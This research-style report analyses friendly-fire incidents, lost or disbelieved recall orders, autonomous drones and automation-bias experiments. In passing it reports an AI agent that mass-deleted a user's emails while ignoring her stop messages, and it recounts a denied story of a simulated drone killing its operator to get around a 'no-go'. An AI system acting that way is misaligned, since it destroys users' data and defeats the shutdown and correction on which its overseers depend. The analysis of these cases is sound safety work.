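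The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new team had just come on watch and did not know that the IFF was faulty. Observers on the cruiser also wrongly believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and correctly believed that the Houthis were firing missiles. The jets appeared on the screens as "unknown". The crew concluded from these two beliefs that the jets were cruise missiles, whereas in the Patriot shootdowns software had labelled the aircraft hostile.

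Accounts differ on how much the equipment mattered. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failure contributed, although the same article describes the IFF malfunction. The Navy's official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions only a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. But the investigators' conclusion, as TWZ quotes it, lists the "deficient condition" of the IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances of the shooting. The equipment clearly contributed, but the investigators still held the captain responsible, partly because he could have understood the faults and allowed for them.

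A naval officer told reporters that the IFF fault was "not just a cruiser issue" and had turned up "across the board". More than 30 of the Navy's surface warships had taken part in the fighting. The Navy has since spent over $55 million on correcting faults in Aegis, but it has not published how much of that went on IFF. Because so many ships had the same fault, checking an identification with another ship might have produced the same error.

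### Five minutes without a cease-fire order

Gettysburg fired two missiles, at 11:25 and 11:26. The first targeted an F/A-18 Super Hornet that was equipped as a tanker and was approaching the carrier to land. Its two crew members saw the missile leave the cruiser and assumed it was meant for a Houthi drone. Then the missile turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. Both survived.

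The other missile headed for a Super Hornet that had just refueled from the tanker. The pilot switched on the afterburners to try to outrun the missile. The crew were close to ejecting when they saw its motor burn out, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

The staff of the carrier's strike group had signs of the mistake as early as 11:25. The staff's lawyer noticed blue (friendly) tracks where the display had shown an enemy cruise missile. Then someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread. But for almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, the officer in charge of the staff's watch, gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire.

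A prompt order could hardly have saved the tanker, but it might have prevented the second launch or led the cruiser to abort the missile in flight. A stop order given after five minutes could have protected only the third jet. The investigators found that people across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, and that the admiral in command should have stopped the second shot. Hawley's complaint about hindsight in the 2003 F/A-18 case applies here too, since only about a minute separated the two launches, but it is a much weaker defence of the minutes that followed.

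The Washington Times reports that the second missile "deactivated before impact", which could mean that someone on the cruiser aborted it. Marine Corps Times, drawing on the aircrew's testimony, reports that it flew past the jet and exploded in the water. Neither report mentions an abort order, so it is safer to assume that the missile missed.

It is harder to establish why the calls to stop had no effect. TWZ reports from the investigation that people ignored them or did not hear them. Investigators could tell the two apart from a weapon's log, but even the people present in a noisy control room may not know which happened. The calls were also pleas, which someone with authority over the cruiser had to turn into an order, and that did not happen.

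The call is also relevant to the hostile-sender route. Published accounts do not name the caller, but "us" suggests it was one of the aircrews. If so, the request came from an object that the cruiser had labelled a cruise missile. The voice should have shown that the label was wrong, but nobody on the cruiser connected the voice on one circuit with the symbol on a separate screen in time.

Software that did connect the call and the track could treat the call as evidence that the track was friendly and drop the hostile label, or treat the label as evidence that the call was a deception. The result would depend on which of the two its designers had programmed it to give more weight. On Gettysburg, the call was true, and the hostile label came from people working with broken equipment.

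### The Black Hawks of 1994

On 14 April 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people on board. The fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone, and the helicopters were carrying American, British, French, Turkish and Kurdish members of a relief operation. The lead pilot, identifying the helicopters by eye, mistook them for Hinds, a Soviet-designed helicopter that Iraq flew, and no automated system chose the targets.

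The helicopters' transponders were set to the wrong Mode 1 code for the zone, and the controllers aboard an American AWACS radar plane had not told the helicopter pilots. When the F-15 pilots interrogated the contacts, they got no friendly reply on Mode 1 and only a momentary one on Mode 4. The Air Force's investigators never found out why the equipment had not worked properly.

The brief Mode 4 reply deserved more weight than it got. A correct encrypted reply is unlikely to come from anything but a friendly aircraft, though it might be another one nearby, whereas a friendly aircraft can fail to reply for many reasons. One correct reply should therefore count for more than several missing ones. Similarly, if a recall is sent five times over a damaged link and only the fifth copy passes authentication, the four failures are little reason to doubt the fifth.

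The pilots then flew past to look at the helicopters. The leader passed about 500 feet above them and 1,000 feet to one side, at some 450 knots, and reported "Tally two Hinds". The Black Hawks had extra fuel tanks mounted on stubby wings, which made them look more like Hinds, and nobody had told the pilots to expect the tanks. The wingman followed and reported "Tally 2". He later explained that he had meant only that there were two helicopters, but the leader took the report as agreement. Like the matching Patriot reports in 2003, the second report made a wrong identification seem better supported than it was.

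Meanwhile, the controllers had information that could have prevented the attack. They had tracked the helicopters as friendly until they disappeared behind mountains at 10:12. Nine minutes later, a controller who thought they had landed got permission to remove the friendly symbols from the screens. By the time the fighters closed in, IFF replies from the same place were appearing on the AWACS again. When the controller heard the word "Hinds", the controller asked the senior director, "Sir, are you listening to this?" The director said yes but offered no guidance. The leader fired about two minutes after the identification.

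Nobody sent a stop order, so none was misread. The helicopter crews were on a different radio frequency from the fighters, so they could not have made a plea like the one in the Gettysburg case. The AWACS crew could have called the fighters off, but according to the investigators they did not think controlling Army helicopters was their job. People who can stop an attack may fail to do so because each assumes someone else is responsible.

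### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Much less is known about the friendly-fire losses in the war that the United States and its partners began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Three American F-15Es came down over Kuwait just after 7 a.m. local time on 2 March. According to Janes, the Kuwaiti defence ministry at first said only that "several" American aircraft had crashed. Later that day, US Central Command stated in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during Iranian attacks with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six people on board survived.

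What fired on the F-15Es is in dispute. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report based on three unnamed people familiar with initial reports. They said that the pilot of a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 launched three missiles at the jets soon after Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. TWZ could not confirm the story independently (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*), and Central Command declined to comment on it.

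New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) instead said that "the general consensus" pointed to a Kuwaiti Patriot battery, but it named nobody who held that view. The official phrase "air defenses" could refer to either a battery or fighters, and Air Data News reports that Kuwaiti fighters were flying air defence missions at the time.

Video offers some support for the F/A-18 account. The Aviationist notes that one F-15E was flying straight and level until a fairly small explosion hit it. This would fit a heat-seeking missile, which the F-15E has no sensor to detect. A radar-guided missile should have set off a warning and prompted the crew to manoeuvre. The F/A-18 account is the stronger of the two on the available evidence, but the video shows only one of the three losses, and first reports of such incidents are often wrong.

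The loss of three aircraft also gives a clue to the identification fault. New Lines Magazine asks whether all three transponders could have failed to answer. As an illustration, suppose that each has a 5% chance of failing and that the failures are independent. Then

chance that all three fail = 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1 in 8,000

A shared cause is far more likely. All three jets might have carried the same wrong code, the shooter's interrogator might have been faulty, or the shooter might not have waited for an answer. In any case, IFF should not have been the last safeguard. Western air forces normally require pilots to inspect an aircraft visually if they cannot identify it by other means. The F-15 pilots made this visual check in 1994, but did it poorly.

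*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that by September the Congressional Research Service, which works for the US Congress, was listing the three jets as friendly-fire losses. The listing does not identify the weapon, and neither government appears to have published the results of an inquiry. It is therefore premature to link the incident to the debate over fully automated weapons, as New Lines Magazine did. The losses are not evidence about whether software can identify a friendly aircraft if a pilot fired the missiles. If a Patriot battery did, their relevance would depend largely on the mode it was in.

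Another loss followed on 4 December 2026, when an American F-16 went down near the coast of Oman, close to the Strait of Hormuz. Two days later, Central Command stated in a preliminary assessment that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (quoted in Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). It added that Iranian drone and missile attacks on shipping and American forces had preceded the incident, and that a full investigation was under way. The pilot was in good condition.

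Pitas and Lang (2026) go somewhat further in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, reporting that the other aircraft brought the F-16 down, but Slayton points out that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet. The pilot may have ejected to escape an approaching missile, as the tanker's crew did in the Red Sea. Iran's armed forces said that another F-16 had fired by mistake, but a semi-official Iranian news agency gave a conflicting account. Central Command has not identified the other aircraft or explained how the targeting went wrong, and none of the reports mentions an attempt to call off the attack.

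### Friendly drones and an unproven case

Ships have also mistaken friendly drones for hostile ones. A Business Insider article republished by Ubirata Online mentions that the German frigate Hessen accidentally targeted an American MQ-9 drone near Yemen in February 2024. The frigate's missiles did not hit the drone.

A drone has no crew to see a missile turn toward it and call for the attack to stop. Its operator may be thousands of miles away and may learn of the attack only when the drone's video feed cuts out. If a weapon shot down a drone that was relaying its recall order, it would also cut the link through which the operator might have corrected the mistake. Since no crew members die when a drone is shot down, such incidents probably receive less public investigation than the loss of a crewed jet.

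Ukraine's loss of an F-16 on 26 August 2024 may also have been friendly fire, but the evidence is weaker. The jet crashed during a large Russian missile and drone attack, and its pilot died. Within days Mariana Bezuhla, a member of the Ukrainian parliament, alleged that a Ukrainian Patriot battery had shot it down. An allegation made so soon after a crash cannot establish what the battery's crew or software did, so the comparison below excludes the case.

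| Case | Identification fault | Degree of automation | Attempt to stop the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hawks, 1994 | Wrong Mode 1 code, brief Mode 4 reply, mistaken sighting | Low: pilots identified the targets and fired | None | Two helicopters lost, 26 dead |
| MQ-9 drone, February 2024 | Frigate mistook the drone for a hostile one | Not established | None reported | Drone survived |
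| Gettysburg, December 2024 | Faulty IFF and data link, "unknown" taken for a cruise missile | Automated tracking and weapon control, captain decided to fire | Voice calls, but no stop order for almost five minutes | One jet lost, one narrowly missed, no deaths |
| Kuwait, March 2026 | Not published | Disputed: a fighter pilot or a Patriot battery | None reported | Three jets lost, no deaths |
| F-16, December 2026 | "Incorrect targeting", unexplained | Not published | None reported | One jet lost, no deaths |

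The Gettysburg case is the only one with a record of anyone asking for the shooting to stop, and one case is not enough to estimate how often such requests fail. Successful requests leave few records, because an attack called off in time seldom leads to a public inquiry.

### How far these failures carry over to machines

The equipment faults would affect an autonomous weapon in almost the same way. On Gettysburg, it would have faced the same missing IFF replies and the same gaps in the shared tracks. It might have an advantage, since software can test every second whether its IFF is working before it gives any weight to a missing reply, and it doesn't rely on one watch to tell the next about a fault. But engineers would have to build a test that detects the particular fault. Gettysburg's faults were intermittent, and the Tornado's IFF may have failed in 2003 without any warning in the cockpit.

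Gettysburg's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the AWACS controller removed the helicopters' symbols in the belief that they had landed. Software stores such an expectation as a probability or as a list of friendly aircraft known to be in the area. If a jet drops off the list, or its probability of being present falls to zero, later evidence may be unable to restore it. The error can then be as hard to correct as a tired crew's. Designers can prevent this by keeping the probability above zero and by not recording an aircraft as landed just because its track was lost.

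The Gettysburg investigators thought that physiological and psychological factors might have reduced the watch's understanding of events. Some of the human failures, such as confusion at a change of shift or hesitation to contradict an admiral, have no direct counterpart in software. If software receives and accepts a valid stop order, it can act within a fraction of a second.

Most of the five-minute delay in the Red Sea occurred before anyone gave an order to stop. An autonomous weapon still depends on people to notice the mistake, agree that it is one and send the stop order. Replacing the cruiser's crew with software would not have changed the battle watch captain's delay, and it could have left less time to intervene. About a minute passed between Gettysburg's two launches, and software that had classified all three jets as missiles could have fired at all of them before anyone reached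 a radio.

Anyone on the cruiser who heard "Stop shooting at us" could have understood it, although it followed no message format and came with no code. A weapon designed to obey only authenticated orders from its own command would ignore the same words. Its designers could let it accept pleas from anyone under attack, but then an enemy pilot could also use one to stop an attack. As a compromise, the weapon could respond to an unauthenticated plea by pausing for a few seconds to request confirmation from its operator. But if the target were a real cruise missile, even that pause might give it time to destroy the ship.

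## Service records: real orders that were lost, refused or disbelieved

No weapon in those accidents received a valid stop order and rejected it. A short search of the web and the news found no public report of an autonomous weapon that mistook its own side's stop order for an enemy trick, or the sender for an enemy, though a longer search through accident files might find one.

### A famous case that never happened

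The best-known supposed example comes from a London conference in 2023. According to IoT World Today's *AI Drone May ‘Kill’ Its Human Operator to Accomplish Mission*, Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force described a simulation in which an AI-enabled drone hunted surface-to-air missiles. The drone earned points for destroying them, but a human operator gave the final "go" or "no-go". Hamilton said the drone killed the simulated operator to accomplish its mission.

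The Air Force denied that any such simulation had taken place. Its spokesperson called the story "a hypothetical thought experiment" (Demarest, 2023, *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*). Hamilton then said he had misspoken. TheBlaze quotes him as saying, "We've never run that experiment," though he still thought the outcome plausible.

Even if the story were true, it would describe a drone that got around a genuine "no-go" because its scoring system rewarded doing so. Nothing in it suggests that the software misread the order or misidentified its sender. Colijn and Podar's hypothetical unit has a similar fault, because it ranks "defend at all costs" above a recall.

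### Why the lack of a public case proves little

Suppose that armed forces have sent *n* recalls to autonomous weapons able to receive them, that the weapons misread a share *p* as hostile, and that a share *d* of those misreadings became public. If the cases are independent, then

chance of no public case = (1 − *pd*)^*n*

If there had been 1,000 recalls, with 1% misread and 5% of misreadings made public, about ten weapons would have rejected genuine recalls, and the chance that the public had heard of none of them would be about 61%. These values are made up, and the real ones are unknown. The number of recalls may well be small, because few weapons in service both choose their own targets and listen for orders after launch.

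The share that becomes public is probably small too. The case of USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship that missed an order to pull back in 1967, shows how long such details can stay hidden. The Pentagon's first press release on the ship deliberately included false information, according to *Attack on USS Liberty (AGTR-5)* (Cox, 2017), which Cox wrote as director of the US Navy's history office. *Attack on a Sigint Collector, the U.S.S. Liberty* (Gerhard and Millington, 1981), an internal National Security Agency history, traces the order almost minute by minute. The agency released it only in 2006, with passages blacked out.

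A military would have even more reason to hide a recall that its own weapon had rejected, because the details could help an enemy work out how the weapon checks its orders. The enemy is unlikely to expose the failure either, because even if it recovered the wreckage, it would not normally know that anyone had sent a recall.

The nearest documented cases therefore involve people, older communications systems and civilian software.

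### Onoda and the surrender leaflets

Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese army lieutenant, is the clearest case of someone who, by his own account, dismissed real orders to stop as enemy tricks. The army sent him to Lubang Island in the Philippines in December 1944 to wreck the airstrip and pier, and ordered him never to surrender. American forces captured the island early the next year, and Onoda retreated into the mountains with three other soldiers. He surrendered in March 1974, after his former commanding officer came to Lubang and relieved him of duty (Langbart, 2023, *Onoda of the Jungle*).

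In October 1945 the group saw a leaflet with the news that the war had ended on 15 August and instructions to come down from the mountains. They took it for Allied propaganda because they thought nobody would have shot at them if the war were over. Late that year aircraft dropped a surrender order from General Tomoyuki Yamashita, the commander of Japan's Fourteenth Area Army. The men studied it and decided it was a forgery. In 1952 aircraft dropped letters and photographs from their families, and the men decided these were a trick too. According to the Philippine Daily Inquirer article *Hiroo Onoda*, Onoda's memoir describes how he convinced himself and the others that attempts to bring them out were enemy ploys.

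Repeating the message did not help, because a capable enemy could have forged every version, even the most convincing leaflet. The group also grew more suspicious over time. One of the four left in 1949 and surrendered the following year. The others saw this as a betrayal and became more cautious.

Their own raids also helped to sustain their belief that the war continued. They stole rice and cattle and attacked islanders, so police and locals kept shooting at them, and they had already taken gunfire as proof of the war. An autonomous weapon could get into the same loop. If it rejects a recall and presses its attack, the defenders will fire at it. Software that counts incoming fire as evidence of a hostile area may then score a second recall as more suspicious than the first.

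Onoda finally accepted an order from a man he knew. In February 1945 Major Yoshimi Taniguchi had ordered him to fight on and promised that "whatever happens we'll come back for you", as quoted by Task & Purpose. When a Japanese traveller found him in February 1974, Onoda refused to surrender without orders from Taniguchi. The Japanese government traced the major, who had become a bookseller, and flew him to Lubang. Onoda surrendered the day after receiving the order.

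This form of authentication was hard to forge, since an enemy could not easily have produced a false Taniguchi in person. But it checked only who gave the order, not whether he had the authority to give it. Onoda rejected an order in 1945 that carried an army commander's name, then obeyed one in 1974 from Taniguchi, who was by then a bookseller. His test also depended on Taniguchi staying alive. If Taniguchi had died in the 1960s, there might have been no order that Onoda would accept. Similarly, a weapon that accepts recalls under only one key can't be recalled if its headquarters loses that key.

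There are good reasons to doubt Onoda's account. Beatrice Trefalt, a scholar of Japan at Monash University, notes that he had access to newspapers and a transistor radio. His memoir's ghostwriter, Tsuda Shin, later said that Onoda knew the war was over and chose to continue the violence. Onoda and his men allegedly killed up to 30 islanders, and HistoryNet says he "barely admitted" this violence in the book.

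If Tsuda is right, Onoda believed the messages and carried on anyway, which is closer to a weapon that ranks its mission above a recall. Other Japanese soldiers stayed in hiding because no news reached them, they feared execution, or they thought surrender dishonourable. A search party would have had trouble telling which of these reasons applied to any of the men, including Onoda.

### An order held back for proof

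The Liberty's missed order began when people, not a machine, failed to verify a genuine message. During the Six-Day War of June 1967, between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the ship was collecting signals off the coast of Sinai. The Joint Chiefs of Staff in Washington decided to move it at least 100 nautical miles from the fighting. Before the order arrived, Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the ship and killed 34 men. Israel apologised and said the attack was a mistake, but some survivors do not believe this.

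Time was short, so a major on the Joint Chiefs' staff skipped the usual channels and called the US Navy's European headquarters directly. Eleven minutes later a duty officer there had a message ready for the Sixth Fleet, which was responsible for the ship. A senior officer, Captain M. J. Hanley, told the staff to hold it. Headquarters accepted spoken orders to move ships only if they came from an admiral or general, or if there was firm evidence of a written order, such as the date and time stamp that identifies a military message. Washington had not yet sent the written order.

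Gerhard and Millington give the times of what followed, here in GMT:

| Time, 7–8 June 1967 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:50 | The major calls the Navy's European headquarters |
| 00:01 | The message to the Sixth Fleet is ready, but Hanley holds it |
| 03:25 | The proof of a written order arrives |
| 04:40 | The Sixth Fleet acknowledges the order, after hearing it three times over a bad connection |
| 09:17 | The Sixth Fleet releases its own order to the ship |
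| 10:35 | The order goes to a station in Morocco instead of the one in Asmara that the ship was monitoring |
| About 12:00 | The attack begins |
| 12:38 | A relay station in Asmara forwards the order to Greece by mistake |
| 15:25 | The naval station in Asmara broadcasts the order |

Nobody at the headquarters appears to have suspected an enemy trick. The rule was a reasonable guard against false or garbled orders, and Hanley's staff rejected this order under it because the caller's rank was too low. They asked the next higher headquarters for proof. Officers there did not answer for about three hours, because the major had told them that the Navy was already acting.

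The wait for proof took 3 hours and 24 minutes, about a fifth of the total delay. Without that wait, and with later delays unchanged, the order would have gone out at about noon, just as the attack began. Sending the order straight to Asmara at 10:35 would have helped more. Judging by how long the stations took over other steps, the ship could have received it soon after 11:00. But even at its top speed of 18 knots, the Liberty would have covered less than 20 nautical miles before the aircraft arrived.

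By obeying a false order to withdraw, the Americans would have lost some intelligence, but they could have sent the ship back once they discovered the error. The staff could therefore have released the message first and looked for proof afterwards. But their rule applied the same standard to any spoken order to move a ship, whether towards danger or away from it.

Cox counts five messages from Washington that went astray. He says one message reached the ship just before the attack, but it only told the crew to carry out an earlier order, which they had never received. An autonomous weapon could fail in the same way if a stop order only cited, by number, an earlier message that the weapon had never received. The order would pass authentication but contain nothing the weapon could act on.

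### Attempts to cease fire during the attack

The attack on the Liberty also involved several attempts to stop the shooting. Israeli jets had already strafed the ship and dropped napalm when a pilot read the marking on its bow, GTR-5, as "CTR-5". Egyptian ships used Arabic script, so the Latin letters suggested that the ship wasn't Egyptian. An air controller in Tel Aviv, already worried because no pilot had reported return fire, immediately ordered a halt and turned away two more jets carrying 500-pound bombs. The order worked because the controller was following the attack, had the authority to stop it and could reach the pilots by radio.

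The Israeli navy's deputy commander had authorised the torpedo boats to use torpedoes, believing that the ship was an Egyptian destroyer. The navy's commander-in-chief cancelled the permission as soon as he heard about it, but the cancellation did not reach the crews, and Cox does not explain why. They fired five torpedoes, one of which hit, and 25 men died in the boats' attack. Unlike the calls to stop at Gettysburg, which went unheeded before anyone had turned them into an order, the cancellation was an order from a commander.

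Aboard the Liberty, Commander William McGonagle ordered his gunners to fire on the approaching boats, then saw what might be an Israeli flag and told them to stop. The air attack had knocked out the ship's internal communications, so he had to shout. One gunner fired before hearing him. Another gun, which was unattended, seems to have gone off when flames reached its ammunition. The boats' crews believed the ship was shooting at them, and they opened fire.

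Just before this, the crews had signalled by lamp "AA", the international code for "identify yourself". Accounts conflict on whether the Liberty answered, but the Israelis reported seeing "AA" flashed back. Their commander, Moshe Oren, had seen an Egyptian destroyer give the same reply in the 1956 war.

Of these cases, this is the closest to the hostile-sender route. The ship's apparent reply fitted a pattern that Oren associated with an enemy, so it could have strengthened the wrong identification. Software trained on recordings of enemy behaviour could make a similar mistake about a friendly craft with damaged equipment. The parallel is partial, because the Liberty was not sending the boats an order and they had already misidentified it.

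### Drones that no order can reach

Scharre argues that much of the risk from an autonomous system depends on the time between its first mistake and the operator's correction. A working link can keep that time short on weapons that accept an abort, such as Patriot and, according to its maker, the Altius drone.

When a drone loses its link, its software typically follows instructions loaded before take-off. *Case Studies in Risk for UAS*, a textbook chapter on drones, describes a set of safe landing sites chosen to fit the mission. For a surveillance drone, flying to one of these sites works much like an automatic recall. A munition that destroys itself in its attack may have no way to land, so its designers must decide whether it should continue, circle or crash somewhere harmless. Some proposed designs treat a lost link as an order to stop.

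Some drones now fly without a communications link to an operator. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones struck a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Ukrainian experts believe that an operator programs these drones to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where their software picks the final target, for example a propane tank.

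This account comes from Ukrainian officials and investigators who examined the wreckage. Reporters saw two similar drones but apparently not the one that killed the civilians. Still, the physical evidence is fairly strong. The experts could read the unencrypted terrain images on the drone's computer, and they said its code showed which kinds of target it was trained to recognise. If they are right, nobody could have called the drones off after launch, whatever their operators learned.

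Without an antenna, the drones also have no control link to jam. This is an advantage in Ukraine, where both sides use jamming heavily, and it also protects the drones from interference by friendly units nearby. Meduza does not report the designers' reasons, so the Zaporizhzhia case does not prove that jamming led to the design. The earlier V2U, which can work where radio control is impossible, also suggests that it did.

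According to Meduza, both armies had previously used machine vision on a large scale only for the last stage of an attack, after an operator had picked the target. Even with this more limited automation, a drone that loses its link during the final approach may still reach the target, and the operator can no longer stop it.

Ukraine says Russia has been testing the more autonomous kind of drone in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukraine's own forces are testing drones in Crimea that select targets independently. The hardware is not a serious obstacle. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the Nvidia minicomputers in the Russian drones cost a few hundred dollars and are available on resale markets, although Nvidia does not sell them in Russia.

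Some designers instead put the human decision before launch. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose and bombed its own target but relied on a map drawn by a person. A map can confine an attack to a chosen area, but someone must still be able to reach the drone to change the map after later news, such as the capture of the radar site in the invented case of the recalled drone.

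If cheap attack drones continue to lose their communication links, a growing number of weapons will be impossible to recall, and false rejection of real orders will mainly be a problem for more expensive weapons that keep their links.

### An AI agent that kept deleting emails

In February 2026, a civilian AI agent ignored stop messages with no enemy or jamming involved. Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began mass-deleting the emails in her inbox and continued after she sent messages ordering it to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," wrote Yue, who had to run to the computer (quoted in Krebs on Security, 2026).

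The article does not explain why the messages failed. The agent may not have processed new messages until it had finished its task, so that the order effectively had not arrived, or it may have processed them but given them less weight than the task. Nothing suggests that it classified Yue as an impostor, so the case is not evidence of a machine mistaking a stop order for a deception.

However, the same article also gives a reason for developers to make such agents check messages more strictly. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages exposed on the internet. Anyone who got in through a misconfigured page could steal the agent's passwords and keys and insert messages into its conversations. Checks strict enough to keep out such an attacker might also block a message that the owner sent from a phone in a panic.

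Yue could also stop the program at the computer, which was close enough to reach, and doing so did not depend on how the program interpreted a message. The operator of a drone in flight has to send even an emergency shutdown by radio, and the drone must then check that the signal is genuine.

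## Experiments with operators and with automated detectors

No published experiment appears to have measured how often a weapon's software rejects a genuine stop order. In related work, researchers have counted the errors volunteers and soldiers make when deciding, with an automated aid, whether a target is an enemy. They have also counted how often software that screens messages or senders for attacks flags harmless ones.

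### Acting on a missing reply

In the 2000s Canada's defence research agency studied a small version of IFF for foot soldiers. A device on the rifle sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. As with aircraft, a missing reply does not prove that the target is an enemy. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises several experiments on how people use such a device, including work that Wang, Jamieson and Hollands published in 2009.

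They wanted to know whether people rely on the device too much or too little, and a count of friends shot cannot settle that. The right amount of reliance depends on how often the device misses a friend. If *e* is the share of targets who are enemies, *f* the share who are friends, and *m* the share of friends who fail to reply, then

chance that a silent target is an enemy = *e* ÷ (*e* + *fm*)

Suppose there are as many friends as enemies and no civilians. If a third of friends fail to reply, a silent target is an enemy 75% of the time. If a tenth fail, the figure is 91%. Someone who fires equally readily in both cases is ignoring the device's reliability. The researchers used the share of enemies and how serious each kind of error is to calculate how ready a person should be to fire, then compared this with what the participants did.

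Participants were bad at estimating the device's reliability. Those who believed it was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but their trust did not match its real accuracy. Telling participants the true reliability led them to rely on the device appropriately. In a later experiment, people also relied on it more appropriately when a single display combined its identification with its reliability.

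In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) tested whether these two kinds of aid prevent fratricide. In a modified video game, 24 volunteers played an infantry soldier at a checkpoint who had to shoot enemies but not friends. They could tell the two apart by weapon, uniform, walk and whether the rifle was aimed. Each person played with no aid, with a rifle-mounted identify-friend-foe (IFF) device, and with a hand-held map that marked friendly soldiers as blue dots. With either aid, people shot more of the enemies and fewer of the friends. The two aids worked about equally well, but this was an easy test for the IFF because its light turned blue for every friend.

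Bryant and Smith then delayed the map's blue dots by 10 seconds for another 24 people. The participants shot about as many enemies as before, but significantly more friends. This happened even when they knew about the delay, because they still could not tell where the friends had gone. Bryant and Smith note that real tracking systems typically lag by several minutes. A weapon whose software keeps a similar map could likewise fail to recognise a friendly aircraft that is relaying a recall if the aircraft has moved since the last update.

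The error rates in this game depended partly on the instructions. In pilot studies, people were so worried about shooting friends that they were too cautious, so the researchers told participants that the enemy was planning to attack an orphanage.

Expectations may matter too. In another experiment that Bryant describes, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and met 48 figures, one at a time. Before some encounters, they read a warning of a general threat in the area. The warning made them report more enemies but did not make them significantly better at spotting real ones. They also mistook slightly more friends and civilians for enemies, though this effect was marginal and the group was small. These results fit what happened on Gettysburg, where the crew expected cruise missiles and mistook friendly jets for them.

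### Advice that contradicts the operator

Someone will send a stop order only if they doubt the machine's label, and Patriot crews had learned to trust those labels. Horowitz and Kahn studied this kind of trust in about 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024).

Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. After answering in most of the real rounds, they received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

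People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they could. With other factors held constant, the chance of changing an answer on AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. The paper treats this as a case of a little knowledge making people overconfident.

That conclusion needs care, because the measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants also found the task very hard, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds (53%), barely better than tossing a coin. If they would otherwise have been guessing, following advice was not obviously a bias.

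Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed the advice and switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

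The cadets scored 77% in practice, against 52% for the public. The adjusted comparison accounts for practice scores, so skill alone probably does not explain the gap. Military training is a plausible explanation, but the experiment did not test it directly. The cadets also took part in 2025, three years after the public, and were students rather than experienced operators.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. If that were right, it would be a very high rate of false rejection, but the number probably measures something else. Each of the 702 members of the public played five easier rounds, and four of the nine equally likely conditions involved AI advice:

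702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 rounds

The published total for the public is 1,592. The paper describes counting only rounds in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer, but that would have produced a much smaller total, so the count seems to include rounds in which the person and the algorithm already agreed. If so, someone who was right from the start and kept that answer was counted as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer. The figures for wrong advice do not have this problem, because they count only people who changed their answers.

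People sometimes reject correct information from a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found that people deferred to a machine much more often. The 135 participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had carried. A humanoid robot then gave its own identification, which was chosen at random without the participants' knowledge. When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their identifications 58.3%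 of the time. Their accuracy was 72.1% before the robot's input and fell to 53.8% in the cases where it disagreed.

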